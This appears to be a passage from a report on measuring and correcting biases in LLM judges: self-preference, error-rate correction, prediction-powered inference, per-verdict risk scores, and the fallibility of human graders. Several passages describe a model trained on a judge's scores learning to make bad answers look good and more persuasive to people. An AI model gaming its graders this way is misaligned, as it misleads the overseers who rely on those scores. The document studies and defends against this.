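A judge's severity cancels out within each row because it applies to both authors, and answer quality cancels out between the rows because both judges read the same answers. The remaining 6 points, called the interaction in statistics, are judge A's bias toward its own answers plus judge B's bias toward its own.

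Human grades can show how much of the 6 points comes from each judge. If people give A's answers 70 and B's answers 66, the real difference is 4 points. Judge A put it at 8 and judge B at 2, so A favours its own answers by 4 points and B favours its own by 2. Judge B's self-preference didn't show in the table because A's answers were better and B still scored them higher.

This division assumes that the judges share no other bias. Suppose both also overrate A's confident style by 3 points. The interaction is still 6, but compared with people, A would now appear to favour itself by 7 points and B would appear to favour A slightly. A judge from an unrelated family can help separate the shared bias from self-preference. If it also overrates A's style by 3 points, it will put the difference between the authors at 7 points, compared with 4 for people and 11 for judge A. The team can then attribute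 3 of judge A's 7 extra points to the shared bias and 4 to self-preference.

Measuring the interaction takes fairly few answers. If a judge's scores for particular answers vary by about 10 points for reasons other than quality, severity and favour, 100 answers per author give a standard error of 2 points. People's scores usually vary more. If they vary by 20 points, comparing one judge with one human grade per answer gives a standard error of 3.2 points with 100 answers per author and 1.6 with 400.

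### Correcting for known error rates

Teams often need one number from a judge, such as the share of answers that are good enough. If they know how often the judge is wrong, they can correct its figure. Let $p$ be the true pass rate, TPR the true-positive rate (the share of good answers that the judge passes) and FPR the false-positive rate (the share of bad answers that it passes). The judge's observed pass rate is

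$$\text{observed} = \text{TPR} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1 - p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If a grader passes 95% of good answers (its TPR) and 10% of bad ones (its FPR), an observed pass rate of 61% means that (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 60%, of the answers are good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) calls this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The two rates come from a sample that people have also graded, and the correction assumes that this sample is typical of the work it is applied to.

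Optimisation breaks that assumption. Suppose a developer trains the model on the judge's verdicts, and the model learns to make bad answers look good. The true pass rate stays at 60%, but the judge's false-positive rate rises to 0.40. The judge now passes 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40, or 73% of answers. The developer applies the old correction and estimates the true pass rate as (0.73 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 74%.

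The corrected figure has risen by 14 points even though the model hasn't improved. It is even further from the truth than the uncorrected 73%, because the formula enlarges the new errors by dividing them by 0.85.

With the new false-positive rate, the formula gives (0.73 − 0.40) / 0.55, which is 60% again. The team therefore has to run the human checks on a sample of the optimised work and repeat them after each substantial round of training or revision.

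A much smaller check can serve as an alarm. The share of bad answers among those the judge passed rose from 6.6% before the training (0.04 out of 0.61) to 22% afterwards (0.16 out of 0.73). If people read 50 randomly chosen passes each time, they should find about 3 bad ones before the training and 11 after. An alarm that goes off at 7 bad answers would miss this change 6% of the time, and would go off 4% of the time when nothing had changed. The check wouldn't detect it if the judge began to reject good work, because nobody reads the rejected answers.

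### Combining a few human labels with many from a judge

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two kinds of label, and it doesn't require error rates. People grade a random sample of the work, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger set. In the version that Shen and colleagues describe,

$$\text{estimate} = H + \lambda\,(J_{\text{all}} - J_{\text{sample}})$$

where $H$ is the human pass rate on the sample, and $J_{\text{all}}$ and $J_{\text{sample}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the larger set and the sample. The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the human ones more closely.

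Suppose people pass 58% of 200 answers, and the judge passes 59% of those 200 but 61% of the larger set. The sample was probably a little worse than the rest. Multiplying the judge's 2-point difference by a $\lambda$ of 0.86 and adding the result to 58% gives an estimate of 59.7%. The judge affects the estimate only through this difference, so a judge that passes too many answers does no harm if it does so equally in both sets. But the answers in both sets have to come from the same version of the model.

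The number of human labels that a team needs depends on the judge. For the example above, standard large-sample formulas give these figures for a standard error of 2 percentage points, if the judge has graded far more answers than people have:

| Method | Human labels needed before optimisation | Human labels needed after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 600 | 600 |
| Error-rate correction | about 220 | about 1,030 |
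| Prediction-powered inference | about 160 | about 380 |

Optimisation makes the judge less useful even to a team that labels new work every time. Correcting for the judge's error rates then takes more labels than ignoring the judge, because small mistakes in estimating the two rates have a large effect when they are close together. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving a poor judge less weight.

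Shen and colleagues proposed another method, constrained estimation, in April 2026. It estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. With few human labels, this can produce implausible error rates, so the method uses those labels to set a range for each rate that should contain the true value with 75% probability, and keeps the estimate within it. This adds a small bias but makes the estimate less erratic.

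The researchers tested the method on toxic-comment classification and on the safety of a chatbot's answers. Its mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation, was up to about 9% lower than that of earlier methods, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more human labels. A version that also groups items by the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

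These savings are useful, but the method can't replace new human checks. Shen and colleagues proved that if a team fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, adding more data doesn't remove the resulting bias. In their experiments, the human labels came from the same population as the rest of the work, and nobody had trained the model on the judge's verdicts. The method also handles only pass-or-fail grades.

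### Which single verdicts need a second look?

All these methods correct an average. They can show that 60% of the answers are good without showing which ones, and a student or an author wants to know about one piece of work. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, October 2026) presents a method for estimating how risky a single verdict is. A panel of judges chooses between two answers, and each judge gives a probability for its choice. On some test collections, the judges repeat the task with the answers in the opposite order or with different instructions.

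A statistical model then predicts each judge's probability from those of the other judges. The risk score combines three warning signs:

- The panel as a whole is undecided.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the rest of the panel would suggest.
- The verdict depends on the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions.

On five collections, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. Among the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% using the best simpler measure of uncertainty. The method also helped with verdicts on which at least 80% of the judges agreed. In one case, the panel unanimously picked the wrong answer, but its verdict was so sensitive to the order of the answers that the risk score was 0.97 out of 1.

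The method ranks the verdicts without human labels. But the error rate in the low-risk half ranged from 6% on one collection to 24% on another, and a team with no labels can't know which figure is closer to its own. A team would need about 140 human labels to estimate an error rate of about 15% with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

The model also uses the panel's common preference as its best guide, so if every judge confidently makes the same mistake under all conditions, the risk score will still be low. Ba and colleagues warn about this themselves, and training on judges' scores encourages such mistakes.

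Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, used human scores to train a separate program for each judge and criterion. Each program predicts, from features such as a text's length and topic, whether the judge will agree with human experts. The system then picks the judges most likely to agree with the experts on each text. It can learn that a judge is often wrong about certain texts, even when the other judges agree with it, but only if its training data includes such texts. Work optimised to score well may differ from the texts in that data.

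### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it removes or reveals | Cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review in a new conversation | Leniency from the shared conversation | Almost nothing | The model's own tastes and gaps in knowledge |
| Held-out grader from another family | Fit with one grader's tastes | A second set of grades | Mistakes that both graders make, gaps in a common rubric |
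| Anchor set | Differences in severity between judges or versions | 10 to 100 human-scored works per version | Wrong rankings, new errors in optimised work |
| Rubric dropout | Some of the tricks that exploit single criteria | Little | Errors that affect every criterion |
| True answers during training | Much of the reward for fooling the judge | Answers to perhaps 10% of the tasks | Tasks without a checkable answer |
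| Crossed design | Favour towards the judge's own or related work | Grades from every judge for every author, plus human grades | Biases that people share with the judges |
| Human labels on optimised work, combined with a judge's | Bias in the average score | Often a few hundred labels per round | Errors in single verdicts, human bias |
| Risk scores for single verdicts | Verdicts that are unstable or disputed | Several judges and repeated grading | Confident mistakes that all judges share |
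| Random assignment and re-grading of auditors | Commercial reasons to be lenient | Independent funding and access | Honest mistakes that both sets of graders make |

A team with little money should begin with new conversations and a held-out grader, because both are cheap and together they address two kinds of sharing. A team that trains a model on a judge's scores also needs human checks, and 50 human readings of the optimised work are probably worth more to it than another 10,000 grades from a related judge.

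### When people can't judge the work well

All the statistical methods above treat the human labels as correct. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good, and human graders pass 95% of the good ones but also 25% of the bad ones. They pass 67% overall, so prediction-powered inference will converge on 67%, and more labels will only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. The risk grows if training makes bad work more persuasive to people as well as to judges.

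More graders won't help if they all lack the same knowledge, so the team needs information that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the work. The engineers in Gujarat could check an audit report by measuring the pollution again instead of judging whether the report was convincing. For AI-written work, somebody can run the program, repeat the experiment or trace a figure back to the data. The author can't pass such checks by writing more persuasively, though they cover only part of what makes work good.

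A team can also test its human graders by mixing work with planted errors into what they grade. If the graders miss a quarter of these errors, the team can use the error-rate formula to correct the human pass rate, as it would a judge's. The correction will be too small if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely when a capable model made the real errors and nobody on the team knows what to look for.
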